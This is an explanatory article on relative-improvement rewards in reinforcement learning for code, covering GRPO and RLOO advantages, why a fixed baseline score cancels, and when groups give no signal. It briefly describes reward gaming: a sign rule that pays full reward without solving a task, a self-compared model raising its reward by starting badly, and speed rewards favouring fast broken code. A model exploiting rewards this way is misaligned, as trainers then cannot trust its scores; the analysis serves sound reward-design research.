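# Rewarding code by improvement over a baseline attempt: effects on the learning signal in reinforcement learning

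## What is a relative-improvement reward, and how does it differ from pass or fail?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. It suits programming because a computer can score the code a language model writes by running it and checking the output against tests. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that running the code gives the most faithful reward wherever tests exist, both for writing new programs and for fixing bugs in existing ones.

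Code is usually scored as pass or fail. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise as a standard recipe for training software agents, which are models that edit a code repository over many steps. A relative-improvement reward is any reward computed from both the score of the new program, or candidate, and the score of a baseline attempt, which is another program for the same task. A candidate that scores higher than the baseline attempt is an upgrade, and one that scores lower is a downgrade.

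### The training loop

Training repeats the same cycle. The model receives a task, such as a competition problem in English, and writes several programs for it. The programs differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Each program is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. A test harness runs every program on the task's unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. A rule then turns each program's test results into a single number, the reward. The training algorithm uses the rewards to compute an advantage for each rollout, then adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

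One training run in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 786,000 programs, over 768 cycles of 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes program y when it receives task x, and R(x, y) for the reward. Training tries to raise J, the average reward over tasks and sampled programs. The direction in which to move the parameters is the policy gradient:

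∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over tasks and sampled programs, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of program y fastest. The reward is just a number that multiplies that direction, so there is no need to differentiate through the compiler or test suite that produces it. This estimator is called REINFORCE. The form given here treats a whole program as one action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, consider this the natural choice for language models because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete.

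A gradient estimate from a handful of rollouts is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct program gets the same weight in that estimate on an easy task as on a hard one, and a wrong program gets none. The standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a number that does not depend on the program being scored. This does not change the estimate on average, and a well-chosen number makes it less noisy. Two algorithms that do this appear throughout the work on code.

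REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, subtracts from each rollout's reward the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. For rollout i in a group of N:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other N − 1 rewards) / (N − 1)

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group average μ, which includes the rollout's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

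The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by σ also gives more weight to tasks whose rollouts score almost alike, because a small σ makes the advantages larger. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model. Li and colleagues set up their experiments so that this limit never applied, which left the advantage formula as the only difference between their GRPO and RLOO runs.

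Both formulas compare a rollout's reward only with the rewards of other answers to the same task. If every rollout in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

### Scoring a program on its own

Suppose a task has K tests, and let s₁, …, s_K be their results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The binary reward is the product of these results, so it is 0 if any test fails. The pass-rate reward is their average, which is the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.9.

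The binary reward gives credit only for what the trainer wants, as far as the tests can detect it. But on hard tasks, if none of the 16 rollouts passes every test, all of them earn 0 and the group provides no learning signal, however much the programs differ in quality. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both give this as the reason for trying the pass rate instead. The pass rate tells partly working programs apart, but it still scores each program independently of the others.

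### Scoring by comparison

For example, a task might have 10 tests, of which a baseline attempt passes 6. The model samples four candidates, which pass 4, 6, 8 and 10 tests. Two simple rules compare each candidate with the baseline. The difference rule subtracts the baseline's pass rate from the candidate's. The sign rule gives +1 if the candidate passes more tests than the baseline, 0 if it passes the same number and −1 if it passes fewer.

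| Tests passed by the candidate | Binary | Pass-rate | Difference | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1 |

Each entry in the difference column is the pass rate minus 0.6, a constant that GRPO and RLOO remove anyway. In the sign column, a program that passes all ten tests earns the same reward as one that passes eight, so a model that always passed eight would collect the full reward without ever solving the task. The binary rule rewards only programs that pass all ten.

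None of the four columns depends on which tests a candidate passes. The candidate that passes eight may have kept the original six and gained two, or it may have broken one of those six and gained three. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses a reward that separates these cases. A base model writes a program, and a second model, the "Fixer", is trained to repair it. The Fixer is given one test that the program fails. The reward is 1 if the repaired program passes that test and every test, public or hidden, that the original passed. Otherwise the reward is 0, even if the repair gains three tests and breaks only one.

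*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "upgrade" and "downgrade" in a narrower sense. Its system takes a program and tries to improve it. The correctness reward is 1.0 if the input program failed and the output passes, 0.5 if both pass, −0.5 if both fail and −1.0 if the input passed and the output fails, where "pass" means passing every test. In the running example the baseline attempt fails, so the candidates that pass 4, 6 and 8 tests all earn −0.5 and only the one that passes 10 earns 1.0. The third candidate gets no credit for its two extra tests. An output that passes always earns exactly 1.5 more than one that fails, whether or not the input program passed, so the four values contain a plain binary reward. *Afterburner* adds separate terms for format and efficiency, and the efficiency term does depend on how much the output improves on the input.

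The baseline can be an average score rather than the score of a single program. *CODESKILL* (2026) trains a model to write skills, which are pieces of guidance for a coding agent. It first runs a frozen coding model four times on each task without any skill and averages the scores. A skill's execution reward is the improvement over that average.

*ReflexiCoder* (2026) applies the idea to successive answers by one model, with a reward that grows with the size of the gain and becomes a penalty when quality falls. It also penalizes an answer that scores the same as the last one, unless that score is already the maximum. The exception matters because a pure difference rule gives 0 both to a model that leaves a perfect program alone and to one that leaves a broken program alone.

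Rewards for speed need other forms because speed has no natural maximum like "all tests passed". In the three systems below, only correct programs can earn a speed reward.

The simplest relative-improvement reward is based on a ratio. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. A correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the baseline attempt's running time divided by the kernel's. One that halves the baseline's running time earns 2.3, one that doubles it earns 0.8, and an incorrect kernel earns 0.

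A threshold rule rewards code for passing a set mark, and the reward doesn't grow with the distance beyond it. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each kernel with two versions of the same calculation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. One version runs in PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode, and the other is optimised by its compiler. An incorrect kernel earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel's running time is more than 5% shorter than the eager version's, and to 3 if it is also more than 5% shorter than the compiled version's.

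The remaining form needs a third program, an expert solution. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, measure what share of the gap between the baseline attempt and the expert solution the candidate closes:

share = (baseline attempt's time − candidate's time) / (baseline attempt's time − expert's time)

Jing and colleagues limit the share to between 0 and 1. If the baseline attempt takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the candidate 4, the candidate saves 6 of the 8 seconds that the expert saves, a share of 0.75. They add a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline attempt and another 0.10 for matching the expert, so this candidate earns 0.91. A correct program that is no faster than the baseline attempt still earns 0.15, just above the 0.10 that a failed program can earn at most. Rewards that combine a share with thresholds, as this one does with two, are common.

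### Where the baseline attempt comes from

The baseline often comes with the task. Jing and colleagues train on tasks that each include a working but unoptimised program, and Baronio and colleagues use the PyTorch code that defines what the kernel must compute. Du and colleagues put the baseline attempt and its measured performance in the prompt. The task then becomes revision, because the model can copy most of the program and change a few lines.

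In repository work, the baseline attempt is the repository before the edit. Its fail-to-pass tests fail at the start and should pass once the model has made the requested change, while its pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing. An agent that edits nothing therefore still gets a score, often a high one, because in the training data that Xu and colleagues examined, most issues had far more pass-to-pass tests than fail-to-pass tests.

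A language model can also write the baseline attempt, as the base model does for the Fixer. The model under training can write it too, as in *ReflexiCoder*, where each new answer is compared with an earlier one. This requires no supplied programs and keeps the baseline near the model's current level. It also gives the model some influence over the score it has to beat, which it lacks when the baseline comes from a dataset or a frozen model.

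### The baseline attempt and the group average

Reinforcement learning textbooks use "baseline" for the number that an algorithm subtracts to reduce noise, such as the group average in GRPO, while papers on code use it for a program to beat. The two are easy to confuse because both involve subtracting one score from another.

The baseline attempt is part of the reward's definition, so under a sign or threshold rule, choosing a different baseline changes which programs earn a reward. In the running example, a baseline attempt that passed 8 tests instead of 6 would change the third candidate's reward from +1 to 0. The group average is calculated afterwards, from the rewards. It depends on which programs the model sampled and rises as the model improves, whereas a baseline program supplied with the task stays fixed. A training run can use both. Most of the systems above compute a reward by comparison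 with a baseline attempt and then feed it to GRPO, which subtracts the group average.

The two ideas were once a single method, which *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) proposed for models that caption images. The method scores a sampled caption, then subtracts the score of the caption the same model produces by greedy decoding (taking the likeliest word at every step). In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) got better results with no extra computation by subtracting a different number, but the greedy version had already spread.

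*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to programming. It gives a program −1.0 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1.0 if it passes every test. It then subtracts the reward of the program that the same model produces by greedy decoding. If the greedy program crashes and the sampled one runs but fails a test, the sampled program's reward becomes −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. The update then makes the sampled program more likely, although it is still wrong, whereas a reward of −0.3 would have made it less likely. If the greedy program passes every test, the same sampled program gets −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3.

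So the greedy program is a baseline attempt in the full sense, a real program that the candidate has to beat. It also does the job that the group average does in GRPO. Le and colleagues estimated the gradient from one sampled program at a time, so they had no group to average over and needed some other number to subtract. (They also weighted each token by the output of a second network, a critic trained to predict test results.)

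Le and colleagues give two reasons for the subtraction. The first is that it lets the model explore imperfect programs, as long as they do better than the greedy one. The second is that it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because the greedy program does not depend on which tokens the model sampled. These reasons are in tension, because if the second holds, the encouragement that a wrong but improved program receives in a single update must average out over many updates.

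## Does subtracting the baseline attempt's score change the gradient?

Under GRPO and RLOO, subtracting the baseline attempt's score doesn't change the gradient if every rollout in the group is compared with the same attempt. The subtraction shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, and both algorithms remove that shift when they compare the rollouts with one another. *CodeRL* has no group average, so the subtraction changes individual updates. In its basic form, the subtraction changes the noise in these updates but not their average direction.

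### Why a shared score cancels

Let r₁, …, r_N be the rewards of the N rollouts in a group, and let c be the baseline attempt's score. The difference rule replaces each rᵢ with rᵢ − c. The group average then falls from μ to μ − c, so a rollout's distance from it is

(rᵢ − c) − (μ − c) = rᵢ − μ

The standard deviation σ depends only on these distances, so it doesn't change, and neither does the GRPO advantage, (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε). In RLOO, the average of the other N − 1 rewards also falls by c, so c cancels when that average is subtracted from rᵢ.

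This follows from algebra on the numbers in a single group, so it holds in every group, not just on average. The training code starts from the same advantages with or without the subtraction, so it produces the same model whatever it does with them afterwards. In the running example, the baseline attempt passes 6 tests, but training under the difference rule would be the same if it passed 2 or none. A difference reward with a fixed baseline attempt is therefore equivalent to a pass-rate reward, and experiments on pass-rate rewards, such as those of Li and colleagues, are also evidence about it.

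### The rule without a group average

A more general rule covers algorithms that score one rollout at a time. Let b be any number that does not depend on the candidate y. Subtracting b from the reward takes the following term away from the expected gradient, and this term is zero:

E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all programs the model could write. The second step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all these programs add up to 1 whatever the parameter values.

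The number b can be random, like the score of a separately sampled program, because the argument works for each value b could take. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states the condition that b must be independent of the rollout's own reward. b can also differ from token to token if it depends only on earlier tokens. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* describes a version where, at each word, the model greedily completes the caption from the words sampled so far, and b is the score of that completed caption.

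RLOO meets the condition because it leaves the rollout's own reward out of the average. GRPO includes that reward, but without the division by σ, this would only change the gradient's scale, because rᵢ − μ is always (N − 1)/N times the RLOO advantage, or 15/16 of it in a group of 16.

The rule also reconciles the two reasons that Le and colleagues give for subtracting the greedy program's score. Suppose the greedy program crashes and scores −0.6. Subtracting that score adds 0.6 to the weight of every program the model might sample. A program that runs but fails a test now has a positive weight, but a program that passes every test has a larger one, 1.6. The programs' probabilities cannot all rise together, so adding the same amount to every weight does not change the gradient on average.

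### What the subtraction does to the noise

Suppose a toy model with one parameter writes a correct program or a wrong one with equal probability, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for the correct program and −0.5 for the wrong one. With a binary reward and nothing subtracted, the gradient estimate is 0.5 after a correct program and 0 after a wrong one, which averages 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward makes the estimate 0.25 in both cases, which removes the noise. Subtracting 10 makes it −4.5 after a correct program and +5 after a wrong one. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take many more samples.

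Subtracting a baseline attempt's score therefore reduces noise if that score is close to what the model usually scores. A single greedy program gives only a crude estimate of this. In the toy model its reward is either 0 or 1, and subtracting either value leaves exactly as much noise as subtracting nothing. This is consistent with Luo's finding that subtracting a different number worked better.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the best number to subtract, which is the average reward with each program weighted by the squared size of its ∇ log π. This weighted average equals the ordinary average only when the squared size is about the same for correct and wrong programs. The ordinary average is nearly as good unless the squared size for one kind of program is about twice that for the other.

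Their experiments show that subtracting a baseline can matter a lot even though it doesn't change the expected gradient. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using binary rewards, and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of such problems. Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled program passes every test, was 15.2% before reinforcement learning. Plain REINFORCE, which subtracts nothing, raised it to 29.4%. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but skips the division, raised it to 37.4%.

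Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Decugis and colleagues point to Adam, the optimizer used in nearly all such training, which rescales each parameter's step so that a tiny but consistent push becomes a full-sized step. If a group's advantages do not add up to zero, every unsampled token receives such a push, upward if the sum is negative and downward if it is positive. These pushes would be negligible in plain gradient descent. GRPO and RLOO avoid the problem because their advantages always add up to zero. The proof also assumes that the current model wrote the rollouts, but these runs used some that were up to 30 updates old.

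Le and colleagues tested the subtraction on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. Their model solved 2.20% of the test problems at pass@1 with the greedy program's score subtracted and 1.36% without. They credit the gain to encouraging imperfect programs. But both models also used the critic, which multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that depends on the token. The proof fails in that case, because the term containing b need not average to zero once it is weighted this way. The subtraction may therefore have changed the direction of learning as well as the noise. A run with neither the critic nor the greedy program could have helped separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

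### When the baseline attempt varies within a group

If each rollout has its own baseline attempt, as can happen when the model writes them, the baseline scores no longer cancel exactly. Suppose the four candidates in the running example, which pass 4, 6, 8 and 10 tests, are compared with baseline attempts that pass 6, 2, 6 and 10. The differences in score are −0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are −1.34, 1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. The update makes the perfect program less likely because its baseline attempt happened to be perfect too.

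Under RLOO, such accidents add noise but do not change the expected gradient, as long as the pairing is independent of the candidate's quality. Under GRPO this is only approximately true. GRPO divides each baseline score by σ, which depends on the candidate's own reward, so the quantity it effectively subtracts also depends on the candidate.

The division has side effects even without a baseline attempt. These are mild with binary rewards. Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), show that GRPO still raises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so the division changes the weight given to each task without changing the definition of success. There is no such guarantee with graded rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division pushed models towards overconfident predictions when they were trained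 to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, while models trained with GRPO without the division stayed well calibrated.

The division can give extreme extra weight to groups with similar scores. If three programs pass 60 of 100 tests and a fourth passes 61, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a perfect program would get if the other three passed no tests. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit that rises as the rewards in a group get closer. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, defends the division as a way to adjust the step size automatically for each task.

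### Dividing by the baseline attempt's score

A ratio rule divides the candidate's score by the baseline attempt's score c. If c is positive and the same for the whole group, this multiplies both σ and each score's distance from the group average by 1/c. GRPO divides that distance by σ, so the factor cancels, apart from the negligible effect of ε. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all rewards, multiplying them all by a positive constant, or doing both leaves the update unchanged for any algorithm that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

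RLOO does not divide by σ, so its advantages keep the factor 1/c. A baseline attempt that passes 2 of 10 tests multiplies the advantages by 5, and one that passes 8 multiplies them by 1.25. The same four candidates would therefore produce a gradient four times as large in the task with the weaker baseline attempt. This may help if weak baseline attempts mark the tasks where the model most needs to learn, but a baseline attempt taken from a dataset may be weak only because somebody supplied a bad program. The ratio is undefined when the baseline attempt passes no tests.

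The effect is similar for speed, except that the baseline attempt's time is the numerator of the speedup. Under RLOO, a slow baseline attempt therefore gives its task more weight.

### Advantages in the running example

The table gives the GRPO advantages for the four candidates under the four rules from the previous section when the baseline attempt passes 6 tests.

| Tests passed by the candidate | Pass-rate | Difference | Sign | Binary |
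|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.51 | −0.58 |
| 6 of 10 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.73 |

The pass-rate column has a group average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.224, so the perfect program gets 0.3 / 0.224 ≈ 1.34. The difference column has an average of 0.1 and the same standard deviation.

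The sign rule gives the same reward for passing 8 tests as for passing 10, so both get the same advantage, and this group doesn't train the model to prefer the perfect program.

Under the sign rule, changing the baseline attempt's score does change the advantages. If the baseline attempt passed 8 tests, the advantages would be −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. If it passed 9, only the perfect program would count as an upgrade, and the advantages would be −0.58 three times and 1.73, the same as in the binary column. With a strong enough baseline attempt, the sign rule is equivalent to a binary reward, because GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of −1 and +1 as from 0 and 1.

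The correctness reward in *Afterburner* also amounts to a binary reward here, because the gap between passing and failing programs is fixed at 1.5. If it were the only reward and each group had one input program, GRPO would compute the advantages in the binary column, which don't distinguish repairing a broken program from preserving a working one.

### What does change learning

Non-linear rules change learning because they do more than shift or stretch the scores. Rules that use signs or thresholds give the same score to some candidates with different pass rates. The Fixer's rule can even rank candidates in the opposite order from their pass rates, since a repair that gains three tests and breaks one earns less than a repair that gains only the required test.

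The non-linearity can also come from the algorithm. *G3PO* (2026) describes group ordinal policy optimisation, which uses only the order of the rewards and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 down to −2. In the running example, the advantages would be −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and a narrow win would count as much as a wide one. Subtracting a fixed baseline score does not change the order, so it has no effect here either.

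The biggest change in the table comes from partial credit, which doesn't depend on the comparison with the baseline. The program that passes 8 tests becomes less likely under the binary reward and more likely under the pass-rate and difference rewards. *Learning from Failures* (2026) objects that binary rewards penalize all failed attempts in a group equally, however close they came to passing. If a team replaces a binary reward with a difference reward and training changes, the change is due to partial credit.

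Showing the baseline attempt in the prompt also changes learning, even though its score still cancels. The model then samples from π(y | x, baseline attempt) instead of π(y | x), so the group may contain correct programs that the model would rarely write without seeing the attempt. This effect comes from the attempt's text, so it would be just as strong with a plain pass-rate reward.

The model can also receive training on the tokens of the baseline attempt itself, as in the self-correction method SCoRe. Suppose one rollout contains a baseline attempt y₁ followed by a candidate y₂, and the reward is R(y₂) − R(y₁). For the tokens of y₂ the general rule still holds, because R(y₁) was settled before the model wrote them. For the tokens of y₁ it fails, since R(y₁) depends on those very tokens. There the subtraction contributes

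−E[ R(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) ] = −∇ E[ R(y₁) ]

which is the direction that lowers the average score of the baseline attempt. The model can raise its reward by starting badly. Leaving the tokens of y₁ out of the update removes this term.

Something similar happens when the baseline attempt is another rollout from the same group, because each rollout then affects the others' rewards as well as its own. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group average changes the objective here. Ignoring the division by σ, the expected update reinforces each rollout according to its own reward minus 1/(N − 1) of the reward it adds to the rest of the group.

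If each candidate's reward is the share of the other rollouts it beats, the total for the group is fixed and the average reward cannot rise. GRPO still trains on the comparison and gives it slightly more weight than normal. This may do no harm for code, since winning usually means passing more tests, but the reward curve would stay flat while the model improved. Gao and colleagues did find harm when the reward was for variety. On survey questions where the model's answers should match the spread of human opinion, GRPO with two samples per question made the model collapse onto the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49.

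### Can the group average reward failure?

In the running example, GRPO with a pass-rate reward makes a failed program more likely because it passes 8 of 10 tests and the group average is 7. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, regard this as a basic flaw in using GRPO with graded rewards. On hard tasks, most rollouts fail and the group average is low, so any failure that scores above the average receives a positive advantage.

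Garg and Venkatesh's remedy, correctness relative policy optimization (CoRPO), sets a minimum reward for an acceptable answer and subtracts the larger of that minimum and the group average from each reward. With a minimum of 0.9 in the running example, the advantages before any division are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, so only the perfect program has a positive one. Once the group average rises above the minimum, CoRPO works like GRPO and favours the best of the acceptable answers. They also tried subtracting the minimum alone, but that keeps rewarding every acceptable answer, even when others in the group are much better.

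They tested both versions on Qwen3-8B, with the model judging code instead of writing it. The model rates two solutions to a programming question, and its reward depends on how far the correct solution's rating exceeds the wrong one's. In one early batch of 512 rollouts, 18% were failures that received a positive advantage under GRPO. In one case, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one +1, for a reward of −1. The group average was −1.125, so GRPO gave this mistaken judgement an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO, whose baseline has a minimum of 0, gave it −1.

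Training used 4,890 examples, mainly pairs of code solutions with one correct and one wrong. The three methods then scored as follows on pass@16, which here means the percentage of pairs for which at least one of 16 sampled judgements was right.

| Pairs to judge | GRPO | Minimum alone | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first solution correct | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, second solution correct | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
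| Code, both wrong | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both correct | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics, first solution correct | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mathematics, second solution correct | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

CoRPO did no better than GRPO on the kind of pair it trained on, but somewhat better on most of the others. The gains are small in absolute terms. The two sets of code pairs with matching solutions together contain 98 pairs. If they split into 50 and 48, which fits the percentages, CoRPO leads by three pairs in each. Pass@16 is also a lenient measure for a judge, since 16 random guesses between two solutions would almost always include a right one.

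The average score over the 16 judgements is a stricter measure, and CoRPO's average was at first only 0.37 on the kind of pair it was trained on. Garg and Venkatesh attribute the slow learning to small advantages. Replacing the ten-point rating scale with a four-point one raised the average to 0.56.

The theory gives another reason for caution. The minimum does not depend on the candidate, so by the general rule, subtracting it alone does not change the expected gradient. Suppose the model could write only the four programs in the running example, each with probability 1/4, and had one adjustable parameter (a logit) per program. The expected gradient for a program's logit is then 1/4 of its advantage minus the average advantage. For the program that passes 8 tests, the group average gives 1/4 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.025, and the minimum gives 1/4 × (−0.1 + 0.2) = 0.025, so this failed program becomes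 more likely in both cases. With the minimum, the update pushes the failed program down a little but pushes the worse programs down more, and the failed program gains part of the probability they lose.

So it is the graded reward that encourages failed programs, and changing the subtracted number does not remove that encouragement on average. A trainer who wants to avoid it needs a reward that gives no credit for partial success. CoRPO can still alter training in practice, because a real model samples only a tiny fraction of the programs it could write, and negative advantages that do not cancel raise the probability of unsampled tokens under Adam.

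Decugis and colleagues class CoRPO with the methods that keep the same objective when rewards are binary. They tested a related idea, doubling the weight of failures, on models that do write code. On the newer version of LiveCodeBench, this gave a pass@1 of 35.7%, against 37.4% for Dr. GRPO. On an older version, after twice as many training steps, it gave 53.4% against 52.6%. They advise adding such a weighting only when the model's outputs have started to become less random.

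## When does a comparison give a signal where pass or fail gives none?

A comparison adds a signal only when it separates rollouts that the binary reward scores alike. If every rollout is compared with the same baseline attempt, and both are scored only as pass or fail, rollouts with the same result still get the same reward. The extra signal has to come from partial credit, from a second quality such as speed, or from showing the model an attempt that changes how often it succeeds.

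### How often a group is silent

Let p be the chance that a single rollout passes every test. Under a binary reward, a group of N rollouts is silent if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − p)^N, or if all of them pass, which has probability p^N. The chance that the group is informative is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

With 16 rollouts, the chance that pass or fail gives a signal is about 15% at p = 0.01, 81% at p = 0.1 and almost 100% at p = 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time gives no signal as often as one that it solves 1% of the time.

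Larger groups help little on hard tasks. At p = 0.01, a group of 64 rollouts is informative 47% of the time, while splitting those rollouts across four such tasks, 16 per task, gives 0.59 informative groups on average. If p is zero, no group size helps.

Informative groups also differ in how strong a signal they give. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, proves that with binary rewards, the sum of a group's absolute GRPO advantages is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. A group with one success in 16 attempts has about half the sum of a group with eight.

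Groups of attempts that give no signal can take up much of a training run. Koyluoglu had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of the problems, its eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

A trainer can also leave the reward alone and choose tasks better. Koyluoglu's method sorts tasks into bins by how often the untrained model solves them, then draws mostly from the bins whose rewards currently vary the most. On a code task with binary rewards, this matched random selection's best accuracy with 63% of the rollouts. An older method, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples replacements. On mathematics, it needed about twice as many rollouts as Koyluoglu's method to reach the same accuracy. But as Koyluoglu points out, choosing tasks only moves effort to where a gradient already exists. A task with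 p = 0 gives no gradient until the trainer changes the reward or the prompt.

### Why upgrade and downgrade labels add nothing by themselves

A reward that depends only on whether the candidate and a fixed baseline attempt pass every test can take only two values within a group, one for candidates that pass and one for candidates that fail. It therefore gives no signal whenever the pass-or-fail reward gives none.

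For example, under Du and colleagues' correctness reward, 16 failed rewrites of a failed program each earn −0.5, so every advantage is zero.

The group would give a signal if its rollouts had different baseline attempts, but that signal would not help. Suppose all 16 candidates fail, and half are compared with a passing attempt and half with a failing one. The first half get a reward of −1.0 and the second half −0.5, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1 and +1. These advantages depend entirely on which attempt each candidate was compared with.

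*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful quantity, the share of prompts whose rollouts receive unequal rewards under a given reward function. A trainer can raise this share by changing the reward or the prompt. But a high share doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because the rewards can differ for reasons unrelated to the code.

### Partial credit and the strength of the baseline attempt

The formula extends to any reward with a finite set of values. If a rollout earns value v with probability q(v), the group is informative with probability

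1 − Σ q(v)^N

Splitting one reward value into several never lowers the probability that the reward is informative, and merging values never raises it. A pass-rate reward splits the failures by how many tests they pass, so it is informative at least as often as the binary reward. A sign rule splits some failures, but it can also merge a perfect program with one that only improves on the baseline.

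For example, suppose a task has 10 tests and the model's programs pass 4 of them with probability 0.40, 6 with probability 0.40, 8 with probability 0.19 and all 10 with probability 0.01. With a binary reward, 15% of groups of 16 are informative. With a pass-rate reward, nearly all of them are. The same is true of the difference rule, because a fixed baseline score cancels. Under the sign rule, the result depends on the baseline attempt.

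| Tests the baseline attempt passes | Chance that a rollout beats it | Chance that the group is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 20% | 97% |
| 9 | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 15% |

The strength of the baseline attempt determines which programs the comparison can tell apart. If the baseline is so weak that every rollout improves on it, all rollouts earn the same reward and the group gives no signal, even when one program is perfect and pass or fail would have given one. If the baseline passes 9 or 10 tests, the sign rule separates only perfect programs from the rest, so it does no better than the binary reward. Against a perfect baseline, a perfect candidate earns 0 and every other candidate earns −1. A rule that rewarded only strict improvements would give no signal against a perfect baseline.

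The useful baselines lie between those the model always beats and those it never beats, and they change as the model improves. A baseline attempt that passes 5 tests gives a strong signal now, but it will give none once the model reliably passes 6. Frequent informative groups are also not enough, because the sign rule gives a perfect program the same reward as any other improvement over the baseline.

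### A second quality

Speed can supply a signal when the pass probability p is close to 1. If all 16 rollouts pass, they get the same binary reward, which gives no signal, but a reward based on running time can still rank them. Speed usually can't help when p is close to 0, because most speed rewards require a correct program first.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several ways to combine correctness and speed in a reward. Its "collapsed" and "two-gate" rewards are −1 for every wrong program, so a group with no correct program gives no signal. Its "blended" reward can give a wrong program credit for speed, which provides a signal but may train the model to write fast code that doesn't work. A collapsed reward may also give a correct but slow program the same −1 as a wrong one. A group containing only these two kinds of program then gives no signal, although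 it would under pass or fail.

### Showing the model the baseline attempt

The remaining option is to change p itself. A prompt that contains a nearly correct program may make a full pass much more likely. If it raises p from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of informative groups rises from 15% to 81% with a plain binary reward. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a similar setup, in which the prompt includes a hint. The variance of a group's rewards there is still m(1 − m), where m is the share of correct rollouts, so a hint can help only by changing how often the model succeeds.

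After training, Du and colleagues tested how the contents of the prompt affected their model's results. The model passed every test on 57.0% of the 300 test problems when the prompt included both its previous program and that program's measured performance. This fell to 54.2% without the program and to 52.5% without the measurements. Removing the program therefore meant that the model solved about eight or nine fewer problems.

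Including an attempt in the prompt affects how hard the task is, even when the reward ignores the attempt's score. If the attempt is perfect, the model can copy it, so the pass probability p approaches 1 and the group stops giving a signal. If the attempt is useless, p may be no higher than with an empty prompt, or lower if the attempt misleads the model.

### COBALT

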